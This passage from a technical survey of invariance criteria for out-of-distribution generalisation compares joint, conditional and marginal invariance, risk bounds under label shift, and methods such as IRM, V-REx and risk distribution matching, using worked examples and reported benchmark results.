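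This can be the same in every environment for all t only if E_e[Y · 1_A] and P_e(Z in A) are too. Together they determine how often each class occurs with Z in A. Since A was arbitrary, P(Y, Z) is also the same in every environment.

Joint invariance is thus the condition for every predictor on Z to have constant risk across environments. A particular predictor can have constant risk under weaker conditions, as in the case of additive noise. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) contains a similar case for classification. In its model, a hyperplane in the space of invariant features determines the label, and noise then flips the label with probability q < 1/2. The classifier that uses this hyperplane errs with probability q at every point, so its risk is q in every environment even if the distribution of the features changes.

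### When the joint distributions differ slightly

A learned representation will at best be close to jointly invariant. If the loss is bounded, small differences between the joint distributions can cause only small differences in risk. Let B be the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss on one example. Let TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Then, for every predictor f on Z,

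|R_e(f) − R_e′(f)| ≤ B · TV(P_e(Y, Z), P_e′(Y, Z))

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2021) proves this for losses between 0 and a bound M. Let A be the set of pairs (z, y) that are more likely in e than in e′. Going from e′ to e, only pairs in A can increase the risk. Each has a loss of at most M, and the total probability of A rises by exactly the total variation distance, so the risk increases by at most M times that distance. Swapping e and e′ bounds the decrease. A loss with a different minimum can be shifted to start at 0, since subtracting a constant from every loss changes both risks equally.

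The bound is often loose. Between θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.3, the probability that X₂ is 0 rises from 13% to 93%, so the total variation distance between the joint distributions of Y and X₂ is 0.8. The loss of f₂ on a single example lies between 0.245 and 0.845, so B is 0.6 and the bound allows the risk to rise by 0.48. The risk rises by only 0.036. The bound has to cover a shift from the examples with the lowest loss to those with the highest, but here the examples that become more common have only a slightly higher average loss than those that become less common.

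Nguyen and colleagues then bound the total variation distance by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The gap in risk is at most (M/√2) times the square root of the KL divergence, which splits into two parts:

KL(P_e(Y, Z) ‖ P_e′(Y, Z)) = KL(P_e(Z) ‖ P_e′(Z)) + E_e[KL(P_e(Y | Z) ‖ P_e′(Y | Z))]

Conditional invariance makes the last term zero, and marginal invariance makes the term before it zero. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper bound, but Nguyen and colleagues bound it by M by keeping every predicted probability above a small floor, which is about 0.05 when M = 3. Even then, the guarantee weakens quickly because it depends on the square root of the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of 0.3.

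They study domain adaptation, in which the learner has labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from the environment where it will be used. Without labels from the second environment, it can measure the shift in P(Z) but not the shift in P(Y | Z), so their method minimises only the marginal term. They justify this by proving that the conditional term for Z is no larger than the corresponding term for the inputs, if Z keeps all the information about Y in the training environment and some technical conditions hold. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on one style and tested on another. The method averaged 69.1% accuracy over the twelve pairs, against 60.6% for ordinary training, but did worse on three pairs, all involving sketches. This is some evidence that reducing the shift in P(Z) helps, but the method saw unlabelled pictures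 from the test style, which are not available in domain generalisation.

### The term that conditional invariance leaves free

In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues separate the two kinds of shift in the risk. They start from the fixed features of a pretrained network and assume that some part of them, Z_S, is conditionally invariant. The rest, Z_U, may relate to the label differently in each environment. To compare a training environment p with a new environment q, they introduce an imaginary environment called the bridge, which has p's joint distribution of Z_S and Y but q's distribution of Z_U given Z_S and Y. In the running example, the bridge is a country with the same animals as the training country, equally easy or hard to recognise by shape, but in the new country's landscapes.

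For a linear classifier f with logistic loss, they prove that

R_q(f) ≤ R_p(f) + |R_q(f) − R_bridge(f)| + D(f)

D(f) measures how much the classifier's scores change on average when Z_U goes from its distribution in p to its distribution in the bridge, with Z_S and Y fixed. The proof works because the logistic loss never changes by more than the score does. The middle term, which Bai and colleagues call bridge covariate shift, is the change in risk from the bridge to q. Only the distribution of Z_S changes in that step, since P(Y | Z_S) is the same in all environments.

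If a classifier ignores Z_U, its scores do not change and D(f) is zero. Its risk is the same in the bridge as in p, so the middle term is the entire difference between its risks in p and q. The only limit that conditional invariance puts on this term is the largest r(z). If Z_S is jointly invariant, the bridge and q are the same distribution, so the term is zero. In the example with two cues, when θ is −0.1 in p and 0.3 in q, the risk of f₂ under squared loss rises from 0.461 to 0.497, so its middle term is 0.036 with X₂ as the stable part. The middle term for f₁, with X₁ as the stable part, is zero.

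Bai and colleagues propose a method that estimates which directions in the feature space belong to Z_U and removes them before training. The estimate comes from pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, such as one bird against two backgrounds. On a set of coloured digits, this raised the test accuracy of ordinary training from 17.0% to 67.9%. On a set of birds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. These gains show how much accuracy a classifier can lose by relying on unstable features. They are not evidence about joint invariance, because the method does not try to reduce the middle term, which remains in the bound on its risk in a new environment.

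### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof of constant risk compares jointly invariant predictors only with each other. In the example with two cues, the predictor 0.3(X₁ + X₂) is not invariant, and its loss is 0.44 + 0.09θ. This is below f₁'s loss of 0.47 in every environment but approaches it as θ approaches 1/3, so the two predictors have the same worst-case loss. If θ never rose above 0.2, f₁ would have the higher worst-case loss, at 0.47 against 0.458.

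The tie at 1/3 arises because X₂ is almost always 0 there, so no predictor can do better than f₁. The minimax theorem for conditional invariance relies on the same condition, and its argument also applies to joint invariance. The environment in that proof keeps the joint distribution of Y and the invariant inputs, and makes the other inputs independent of them. Therefore, if 𝓔 contains every distribution with a given P(Y, X_S), the best predictor on X_S has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, and that risk equals its training risk. If 𝓔 is smaller, there is no such guarantee. Kühne and colleagues extend the minimax theorem from squared loss to every loss for which the mean is the best prediction, including losses for classification, but their version also gives no guarantee for a smaller 𝓔. The minimax result in *FAIRM* (2024) has a similar limit, because its measure of error compares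 a prediction rule with other invariant rules and assigns a higher loss to any rule that is not invariant.

If P(Y, Z) is fixed, risk is constant across environments but not necessarily low, because Z carries the same amount of information about Y in every environment and cannot carry more than the inputs do in the least informative one. According to a theorem in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025), imposing a fixed joint distribution raises the training risk by at least an "information gap". This gap is the extra information the inputs carry about the label in each of the other training domains, compared with the least informative one, summed over those domains.

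The proof also assumes that P(Y, Z) is the same in all of 𝓔. The training environments cannot establish this, just as they cannot establish conditional invariance. If θ were −0.10 in one training environment and −0.09 in another, the joint distributions of Y and X₂ would differ by a total variation distance of 0.02, which is too small to detect with a modest sample. But the distance from either of them to an environment with θ = 0.3 would be about 0.8.

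### Models that already assume joint invariance

Several examples used to argue for conditional invariance contain features that are jointly invariant. The shape in the two-bit example is one. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, build the assumption into a more general model. A label Y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, nature draws invariant features Z_c from a normal distribution with mean Yμ_c and variance σ_c², and environmental features Z_e from one with mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e². The input X is a function of Z_c and Z_e from which both can in principle be recovered. Only μ_e and σ_e² change between environments, so the joint distribution of Y and Z_c is fixed, as Rosenfeld and colleagues state. The best classifier on Z_c predicts from the log-odds

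log(η / (1 − η)) + (2μ_c / σ_c²) · Z_c

and by the proof above its risk is constant.

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' summary of the reasoning behind IRM, features that are not invariant have different joint distributions with the label in different environments, so no fixed classifier on them can be optimal everywhere. The cue X₂ is a counterexample to that inference, and their model contains others. Suppose there is one environmental feature, the classes are equally common, and μ_e equals σ_e² in every environment. The log-odds of the label given Z_e are then always 2Z_e, so the same classifier is optimal everywhere. But its error rate is 8% where μ_e is 2, 16% where it is 1 and 31% where it is 0.25. A learner who requires only conditional invariance could accept this feature and, if μ_e were large in all the training environments, might prefer it to Z_c.

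The fixed η matters for conditional invariance as well, because under label shift P(Y | Z_c) would change too.

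## Why joint invariance is too strict

Although joint invariance would have picked the better of the two cues, Kamath and colleagues call it too strict for some problems. No representation can satisfy it if P(Y) differs between environments. They also describe other problems where IRM allows the intuitively correct predictor but joint invariance allows only a constant one.

### Different class frequencies

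Joint invariance requires P(Y) to be the same in every environment, so it is impossible if 10% of the patients at one hospital have a disease and 30% at another. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, state this as an impossibility result for every φ.

Even perfect features can fail joint invariance. Let Z = φ(X) be the result of a blood test that detects the disease without error. A doctor who follows the test makes no mistakes at either hospital, yet the test is not jointly invariant, because the probability of "diseased and positive" is 0.1 at one hospital and 0.3 at the other. Joint invariance would require every classifier on Z to have the same risk at both hospitals, including useless ones such as "call everyone healthy", which errs on 10% of the patients at one hospital and 30% at the other.

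Joint invariance is too strict because no features satisfy it, not even perfect ones. A modeller who needs one predictor that works everywhere does not need a guarantee about every other predictor.

The impossibility of joint invariance matters less when the class frequencies are close. The total variation distance between two joint distributions is at least the distance between their label distributions, and the two distances are equal under class-conditional invariance. If the hospitals had prevalences of 10% and 12%, a representation with the same P(Z | Y) at both would leave a distance of 0.02, so no classifier using it could have error rates that differ between them by more than two percentage points. With class shares of 50% and 90%, the distance is at least 0.4, so the guarantee allows a gap of at least 40 points and is of little use.

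### The cost of aligning the features anyway

Joint invariance requires P(Z) to be the same in every environment, and many methods aim for this marginal invariance directly. In domain-adversarial training, for example, a second network learns to predict the environment from Z, while φ is trained to make those predictions worse. If class frequencies differ across environments, aligning P(Z) forces errors. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) derive a lower bound on these errors in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

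Their bound uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their even mixture. Its square root, written d here, is a distance. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the error rates of one classifier, based on one representation Z, in two environments. Then

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ · [d(P₁(Y), P₂(Y)) − d(P₁(Z), P₂(Z))]²

The theorem assumes that Y has two values, that the input determines Y within each environment, and that the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions.

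The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between the label distributions in the two environments. The distance between the label and prediction distributions is at most √ε₁ in the first environment and √ε₂ in the second. The distance between the two prediction distributions is at most d(P₁(Z), P₂(Z)), because the predictions are a function of Z and applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. The distance between the label distributions is therefore at most the sum of these three bounds. Squaring and rearranging gives the result.

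If 50% of the pictures in one country show cows and 90% do in another, an even mixture of the two has 70% cows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions is then 0.147 with base-2 logarithms, which give the maximum of 1 that Zhao and colleagues state. If P(Z) is the same in both countries, the two error rates must add up to at least half this divergence, about 0.073.

This understates the cost considerably. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, study groups of people rather than environments, but the mathematics carries over. If P(Z) is the same in both countries, any classifier on Z answers "cow" equally often in both, say for a share q of the pictures. In a country where the share of cows is π, at least |π − q| of the answers must be wrong. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the class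 shares:

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂| = 0.4

At least one country then has an error rate of 20% or more. This holds even if the input does not determine the label. The argument also applies to imperfect alignment, since the shares of "cow" answers can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z. For the error rates to add up to only 0.1, that distance must be at least 0.3.

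Both bounds extend beyond two classes. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the Jensen–Shannon version to any number of classes and to labels that the input does not fully determine. For numerical outcomes, *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives a bound using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the distribution of blood pressure at one hospital were the same as at another but shifted up by 10 points, and a predictor's outputs had the same distribution at both, its average absolute errors at the two hospitals would add up to at least 10 points.

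A bound of zero does not guarantee low error, because alignment can also match the wrong classes, as in the two-circles example. In a similar example from Zhao and colleagues, the class frequencies are equal, so the bound is 0, but every classifier's error rates add up to 1.

### Evidence from unequal prevalences

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured how much performance drops when representations are aligned across environments, which in their study were demographic groups. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the difference in prevalence, they removed half of the positive examples from the lower-prevalence group. They then compared alignment with ordinary training by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

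On the tabular data, marginal alignment lowered the AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.19, with the largest drop from 0.90 to 0.71. Alignment within each class kept it within about 0.03 of ordinary training. On the X-rays, either kind of alignment lowered the AUROC by only 0.01, but the alignment was also less complete. A separate classifier could still predict the group from Z with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data.

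They also trained a model on groups with equal prevalence and then tested it on groups whose prevalences differed. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, which marginal alignment had reduced to 0.02, grew to 0.19. A representation can be marginally, and even jointly, invariant in training only because the training environments happen to have the same class frequencies, so the invariance may not hold in unseen environments.

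Zhao and colleagues report a related pattern from applying domain-adversarial training to pairs of handwritten and photographed digit datasets with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the unlabelled dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled one kept improving. They attribute the decline to the differing frequencies, and they saw the same pattern with datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. The curves fit that explanation, but alignment that matched the wrong digits to each other could also produce them.

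### Marginal and class-conditional invariance exclude each other

Adding class-conditional alignment, so that cows match cows and camels match camels, does not repair marginal alignment under label shift. Luo and Ren prove that the two requirements then contradict each other unless the features lose information about the label. With two classes this follows from the earlier point about mixtures: if cows and camels differ in their distribution of Z, only one share of cows can produce a given P(Z). Under label shift the share of cows differs between countries while P(Z) stays the same, so cows and camels must have the same distribution of Z, and Z carries no information about the animal. In the countries with 50% and 90% cows, the best use of such a Z is to answer "cow" every time, which gives error rates of 50% and 10%. Their sum is 0.6, compared with a minimum of 0.4 under marginal alignment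 alone.

With more than two classes, the theorem assumes that the class distributions of Z are linearly independent, which roughly means that no class looks like a mixture of the others. Z can be useful even when this assumption fails. Suppose Z separates cows from camels but not one-humped camels from two-humped ones. If one-humped camels replace some of the two-humped ones, P(Y) changes but P(Z) and P(Z | Y) do not. P(Y, Z) also changes, so joint invariance still fails unless the modeller merges the two kinds of camel into one class.

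Luo and Ren conclude that no choice of φ can correct for the label frequencies, so the learner has to do so explicitly by reweighting the classes.

### Inputs of varying quality

Joint invariance may leave only a constant predictor even when P(Y) is fixed. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) object similarly to marginal invariance in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Under covariate shift, they argue, the training data must cover the inputs the learner will meet later, but those inputs need not be equally common in training and deployment. Features whose frequency varies between environments are often the ones that matter for prediction, and alignment removes them.

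An invented example shows how bad this can get. The label Y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the two are equally likely in every environment. The input consists of a reading X, which is also +1 or −1, and a flag that marks the reading as clean or noisy. A clean reading is wrong 5% of the time and a noisy one 20% of the time, for cows and camels alike. Environments differ only in the share s of noisy readings, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the animal.

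Conditional invariance holds for the whole input. In every environment, if the reading is +1, the probability of a cow is 0.95 when the flag is clean and 0.8 when it is noisy. A predictor that outputs the reading has an error rate of 0.05 + 0.15s, where s is the fraction of inputs flagged noisy, so its error never exceeds 20%.

A deterministic φ sorts the four possible inputs into groups. For any group A, the share of cows with clean readings that fall into A is 0%, 5%, 95% or 100%, depending on which clean readings A contains. For cows with noisy readings, the share is 0%, 20%, 80% or 100%. The overall share of cows in A is the average of these two shares, weighted by 1 − s and s, so it stays the same for different values of s only if the two are equal. They are equal only at 0%, when A is empty, or at 100%, when A contains all four inputs. A jointly invariant φ must therefore put every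 input into the same group, which leaves only a constant predictor, with an error rate of 50%.

Two environments with different values of s are enough for this result. A learner that enforced joint invariance exactly would discard a predictor that is at least 80% accurate in every environment and keep one that is no better than chance.

### Adding noise to the clean inputs

A defender of joint invariance can reply that φ need not be deterministic. Let Z be the reading with the flag removed, but flip each clean reading with probability 1/6. A clean reading then disagrees with the label with probability

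0.05 · 5/6 + 0.95 · 1/6 = 0.2

which is the error rate of the noisy readings. Z now agrees with Y 80% of the time whatever the flag says, so P(Y, Z) is the same for every s.

| Predictor | No noisy readings | Half noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the reading | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Flip clean readings with probability 1/6 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

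The worst-case error rate is 20% with or without the flips. No predictor can do better, because 20% is the lowest possible error rate when all readings are noisy. Joint invariance therefore doesn't worsen the worst case here, but it raises the error rate in easier environments to as much as four times what it was.

The "information gap" theorem in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* gives a lower bound on how much joint invariance raises cross-entropy loss. A clean reading carries 0.71 bits of information about Y and a noisy one carries 0.28 bits. For one environment with only clean readings and one with only noisy readings, the theorem implies that a jointly invariant representation must raise the total loss by at least 0.44 bits. The random flips raise it by exactly this amount, so no jointly invariant representation has a lower total loss. The constant representation raises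 it by 0.99 bits.

Requiring φ to be deterministic is also less restrictive for photographs than for an input with four values. The last digits of a few pixels are close to random, so a deterministic φ could use them to decide which readings to flip, provided that these digits behave the same way in every environment.

Still, few people would choose to deploy the version with flips. It is never more accurate than the plain reading, and it is less accurate wherever some readings are clean. Parikh and colleagues warn of the same effect in fairness, called levelling down, where a method equalises the groups by serving the best-served group worse. In this example "too strict" means that the learner gives up accuracy in easy environments and gains only a constant error rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the easy environments matter, and the worst-case risk gives them no weight.

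In practice, learners rarely enforce an invariance exactly, and instead add a weighted penalty to the training loss. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the weight on class-conditional alignment from 0 to 10 on one split of the PACS image benchmark. As the weight increased, the class-conditional distributions moved steadily closer together, but accuracy on the unseen style peaked at a moderate weight and collapsed at the largest ones. The paper's explanation is that strong alignment removes label-relevant structure along with the differences in style. Because joint invariance is stricter than class-conditional invariance, the result suggests caution about fully enforcing joint invariance, though it comes from a single split.

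### When the worst case suffers too

The flips preserve the worst case only because adding noise can turn clean readings into noisy ones. Other inputs differ in the kind of error rather than the amount. Suppose one type of camera mistakes 20% of cows for camels but never mistakes a camel for a cow, while another type mistakes 20% of camels for cows but never mistakes a cow for a camel. Cows and camels are equally common, the share of each camera type varies from 0 to 1, and the input again includes a flag for the type.

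A predictor that answers with the reading errs on 10% of the pictures in every environment, and no predictor has a lower worst-case error. But the reading is not jointly invariant, because the kind of mistake depends on the mix of cameras. To make Z jointly invariant, the learner must add noise until both camera types produce the same errors. The way that adds the fewest errors is to randomly change one in six "camel" readings from the first type to "cow", and one in six "cow" readings from the second type to "camel". Each animal is then misread one time in six, whichever camera took the picture.

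The jointly invariant predictor now has an error rate of 16.7% everywhere, against 10% for the plain reading. Both risks are constant, so the jointly invariant predictor also has the higher worst-case risk. Joint invariance is too strict here even for a modeller who cares only about the worst case, because it equalises the two kinds of error separately when only their total affects the risk.

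## Intermediate criteria that compare losses across environments

In the example of the two camera types, joint invariance cost accuracy because it equalised two kinds of error whose total was already constant. A modeller who only wants a stable loss can ask for that directly, by comparing losses across environments instead of distributions of Y and Z. From strictest to loosest, three such criteria are:

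- Equal loss distributions: large and small losses are equally common in every environment.
- Equal risks: the average loss is the same in every environment. This is risk invariance.
- Similar excess risks: a classifier's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk that any classifier on Z has in the same environment. Every classifier with a small excess risk in one environment must also have a small one in the others.

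Joint invariance implies all three, since it fixes the loss distribution of every classifier on Z, and with it every risk, including the lowest.

Each of the three criteria can hold when the next stricter condition fails. With the two camera types, the best probability forecast from the reading and the flag has a cross-entropy loss of 0 on 40% of pictures, log(6/5) on 50% and log 6 on 10%, whichever camera took them. The loss distribution is the same for any mix of cameras, but P(Y, Z) depends on the mix. Risks can also be equal when loss distributions differ. Suppose a forecast of blood pressure is always 10 points off at one hospital, while at another it is exactly right for three patients in four and 20 points off for the fourth. The mean squared error is 100 at both. In the foggy countries the risks differ, at 5% and 30%, but the same classifier is the best possible in both, so its excess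 risk is zero in both.

The table gives the error rate of the best predictor that each criterion allows in examples from the previous sections. When the risk is the error rate, each loss is 0 or 1, so equal risks and equal loss distributions are the same condition.

| Example | Joint invariance | Equal risks | Similar excess risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect blood test, prevalence 10% or 30% | No representation qualifies | 0% | 0% |
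| Two camera types with opposite mistakes | 16.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Clean and noisy readings | 20% | 20% | 5% to 20% |
| 10% or 60% of pictures foggy | 50% | 50% | 5% to 30% |

Requiring equal risks avoids the extra risk that joint invariance causes in the top two rows, but not in the bottom two, where some environments are harder than others. In the foggy countries, a classifier that misclassifies a fraction a of the clear pictures has risks of 0.9a + 0.05 and 0.4a + 0.3. These are equal only if a is 0.5, which is the error rate of guessing.

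### Matching the distribution of losses

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, train a network to have the same distribution of losses in every training environment. They add a penalty to the average loss:

minimise average loss + λ · (1/m) Σ_e MMD²(T_e, T)

Here m is the number of training environments, T_e is the distribution of the losses on single examples in environment e, and T is the distribution for the pooled data. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are from samples alone:

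MMD²(T_e, T) = E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)]

The losses a and a′ are random draws from T_e, and b and b′ are random draws from T. The function k is a similarity score that equals 1 for two identical losses and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The formula compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them. With the bell-shaped k that Nguyen and colleagues use, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

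The penalty is not enough on its own. A classifier that gives every picture a probability of one half has a loss of log 2 on each, so its loss distribution is the same in every environment, and only the average loss in the objective rules this classifier out.

Many methods instead match distributions of features, which often have hundreds of dimensions. Samples are sparse in that many dimensions, so estimates of the distance between distributions become unreliable. A loss is a single number per example, which makes its distribution much easier to estimate. The loss-matching method still needed fairly large batches of 70 to 100 images on most datasets.

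In practice, Nguyen and colleagues compare the pool with only the environment that has the highest average loss. They argue that this gives an upper bound on the full penalty, which is true if that environment is also the furthest from the pool. On DomainNet, which has 586,575 images in six styles, this cut training time from 9,854 to 7,749 seconds and gave an accuracy of 43.4%, against 43.1% with the full penalty.

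The main controlled test of risk distribution matching used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues built as an image version of the two-bit example, with the same error rates for shape and colour. Starting from a network given 400 steps of ordinary training, risk distribution matching reached a test accuracy of 72.4%. ERM reached 27.9%, and matching feature distributions with the same MMD distance reached 66.4%. V-REx, which equalises only the average losses, reached 71.6%. A network trained on grey digits, which cannot use colour, reached 72.1%.

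Matching losses thus worked better than matching features, but matching the whole distribution of losses improved on V-REx by only 0.8 points, with reported margins of ±1.0 and ±0.5. All the methods depended on ordinary training beforehand. From a random start, risk distribution matching reached only 56.3% and V-REx 55.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues also used DomainBed, a benchmark in which a network is trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one. Over five image datasets, the average accuracy was 64.8% for risk distribution matching, 63.3% for ERM and 61.9% for V-REx. Much of V-REx's shortfall came from DomainNet, where it reached only 33.6%. On the other four datasets, the averages were 70.1% for risk distribution matching, 68.9% for ERM and 69.0% for V-REx.

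### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, introduced V-REx, which penalises the variance of the training risks:

minimise Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

With β = 0, V-REx is the same as ERM if all the environments count equally. Increasing β pushes the risks towards equality. In the cows and camels example, the grass rule has risks of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training countries, and the shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both. The sums are 0.3 and 0.5, so ERM selects the grass rule. The variance of the risks is 0.0025 for the grass rule and 0 for the shape rule, so V-REx selects the shape rule once β exceeds 80, even though its risk is higher in both training countries.

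Krueger and colleagues justify this by extrapolation. Risk is linear in the distribution of the data, so if an environment's distribution is a weighted sum Σ_e λ_e P_e of the training distributions, with weights that sum to 1, its risk is the same weighted sum of the training risks. If the training risks are all equal, the risk in the new environment equals them, even if some of the weights are negative. For example, the distribution in the country where only one cow in ten stands on grass is 8 times that of the 80% country minus 7 times that of the 90% country, since 8 · 0.8 − 7 · 0.9 = 0.1. The grass rule's training risks are unequal, at 0.2 and 0.1, and its risk in this country is 8 · 0.2 − 7 · 0.1 = 0.9.

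Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest training risk, which is equivalent to allowing only weights of zero or more. It would keep the grass rule, whose largest training risk is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the shape rule. Krueger and colleagues' minimax version of risk extrapolation allows weights down to some negative limit, and it switches to the shape rule when that limit is below −0.5. It also includes some combinations that correspond to no possible environment, because their negative weights give negative probabilities. Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective.

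The argument covers only shifts along directions in which the training environments already differ. If fog were equally common in both training countries, equal risks there would not be evidence about the risk in a country with more fog.

Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks can identify the causes of Y. They assume that the data follow a linear model, that the inputs include all the causes of Y, that Y's noise is the same in every environment, and that the environments include three interventions on each input that set it to three different values. If a predictor's coefficient on an input is off by α, then setting that input to x adds αx to the prediction error. The mean squared error is then a quadratic function of x with leading term α²x². If α is not zero, such a function takes the same value at most twice, so three equal risks require α = 0. The proof applies this argument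 to the wrongly weighted input that comes last in the causal order, so that the intervention does not alter the other wrongly weighted inputs. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of the errors to match across environments, but this result only requires their mean squares to match.

#### The case from covariate shift

The strongest argument for V-REx over IRM is that it can help under covariate shift. If P(Y | X) is fixed, the whole input already satisfies conditional invariance, so IRM's constraint excludes nothing and IRM should do no better than ERM. P(X) can still affect what a model learns, because a model that is too simple, or has too little data, will fit the common inputs well and the rare ones badly. V-REx counteracts this by penalising differences in risk between environments.

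An example from Krueger and colleagues shows the effect in an extreme form. A share q of the inputs are "costly" and the rest are "cheap", and the model cannot tell them apart, so it answers "cheap" with some fixed probability p. Calling a cheap input costly loses u, and calling a costly input cheap loses v. The risk is

R_q = (1 − p)(1 − q)u + pqv

Suppose u = 1 and v = 3, and the training environments have q = 0.1 and q = 0.2. ERM and group DRO both always answer "cheap", with risks of 0.3 and 0.6. This rule's risk would be 3 if every input were costly. The two training risks are equal only if p = u/(u + v) = 0.25, and the risk is then 0.75 for every q. This is the lowest possible worst-case risk when q can be anything from 0 to 1. But if q never exceeded 0.25, always answering "cheap" would be at least as good in every environment.

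Krueger and colleagues tested the argument on three variants of Coloured MNIST that added covariate shift. The training environments differed in how often each class appeared, in how often certain digits appeared, or in the shade of each colour. Changing the class frequencies also changes P(Y), so that variant is not a pure covariate shift. V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three. To rule out poor hyperparameter choices, they tried 340 random combinations at each level of shift. Where the training environments differed most, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials for the three variants. These results support the claim that IRM struggles under covariate shift, but V-REx also failed in most trials at that level of shift.

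On the original Coloured MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy and IRM 66.9%, against 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for group DRO. Krueger and colleagues note that they tuned on the test set for some of their Coloured MNIST results. When they chose settings using only data from the training domains, V-REx had no clear advantage on the four DomainBed datasets they ran. It reached 52.1% on Coloured MNIST and 85.8% on PACS, compared with 52.0% and 85.7% for ERM.

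V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM, averaged over ten runs, when used to train simulated robots on two control tasks with misleading features added to the robots' observations. The mix of situations and the amount of noise both vary naturally in these tasks, which could have made V-REx do worse than IRM.

### When the noise in the outcome changes

The proof that equal risks identify the causes assumes that Y is equally hard to predict from its causes in every environment. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performs poorly when this fails. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, explain why with a linear model of one cause and one effect:

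X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y, X₂ = Y + N₂

The noise terms N₁, N_Y and N₂ are independent, with mean zero and variances σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂². (Their own method, quantile risk minimisation, minimises a high quantile of the risk across environments, and at the strictest setting it also requires equal risks.) A predictor β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ has the error

(β₁ + β₂ − 1)N₁ + (β₂ − 1)N_Y + β₂N₂

and therefore the mean squared error

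R = (β₁ + β₂ − 1)²σ₁² + (β₂ − 1)²σ_Y² + β₂²σ₂²

If a variance changes between environments, the risk stays constant only if that variance's coefficient in the risk is zero. If only the noise in Y changes, β₂ must be 1. The risk is then β₁²σ₁² + σ₂², which is lowest at β₁ = 0, so the chosen predictor is X₂, the effect of Y. The table gives the other cases.

| What changes between environments | Equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk | Its risk |
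|---|---|---|
| σ₂², with or without σ₁² | X₁, the cause | σ_Y² |
| σ_Y², with or without σ₁² | X₂, the effect | σ₂² |
| σ₁² only | A weighted average of X₁ and X₂ | σ_Y²σ₂² / (σ_Y² + σ₂²) |
| σ_Y² and σ₂² | None | – |

When only σ₁² changes, Eastwood and colleagues give the solution as X₁ or X₂ alone, whichever has the smaller noise. But their formula gives a lower risk when both inputs are used, with β₂ = σ_Y²/(σ_Y² + σ₂²). If σ_Y² = σ₂² = 1, equal weights give a risk of 0.5, and either input alone gives 1. The solution with this β₂ is the ordinary regression on both inputs. It is also conditionally invariant, because changing the spread of X₁ does not change the distribution of Y given X₁ and X₂.

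IRM behaves differently when the noise in Y changes. It selects the cause, as in the earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues, where X₂ was almost a copy of Y. The cause has risks of 10 and 20 in the two environments there, and the effect, X₂, has a risk of 1 in both. V-REx selects X₂ because its risks are both lower and equal. Matching whole loss distributions also selects X₂, because the prediction error of X₂ is N₂, whose distribution never changes.

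Eastwood and colleagues argue that the choice between a fixed function and equal risks depends on the goal. Those who want to find the causes of Y should look for a fixed function, such as the mean of Y given its causes, because it stays the same when the noise changes. Those who want stable performance should look for equal risks. For example, if σ_Y² grows without limit, so does the risk of predicting Y from its cause, while the risk of predicting Y from its effect stays at σ₂².

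Performance stays stable only while the link from Y to X₂ is unchanged, and a constant σ₂² across the training environments does not guarantee that it will stay constant. The disagreement is therefore about whether future environments in 𝓔 will change the noise in Y or the process that produces Y's effects.

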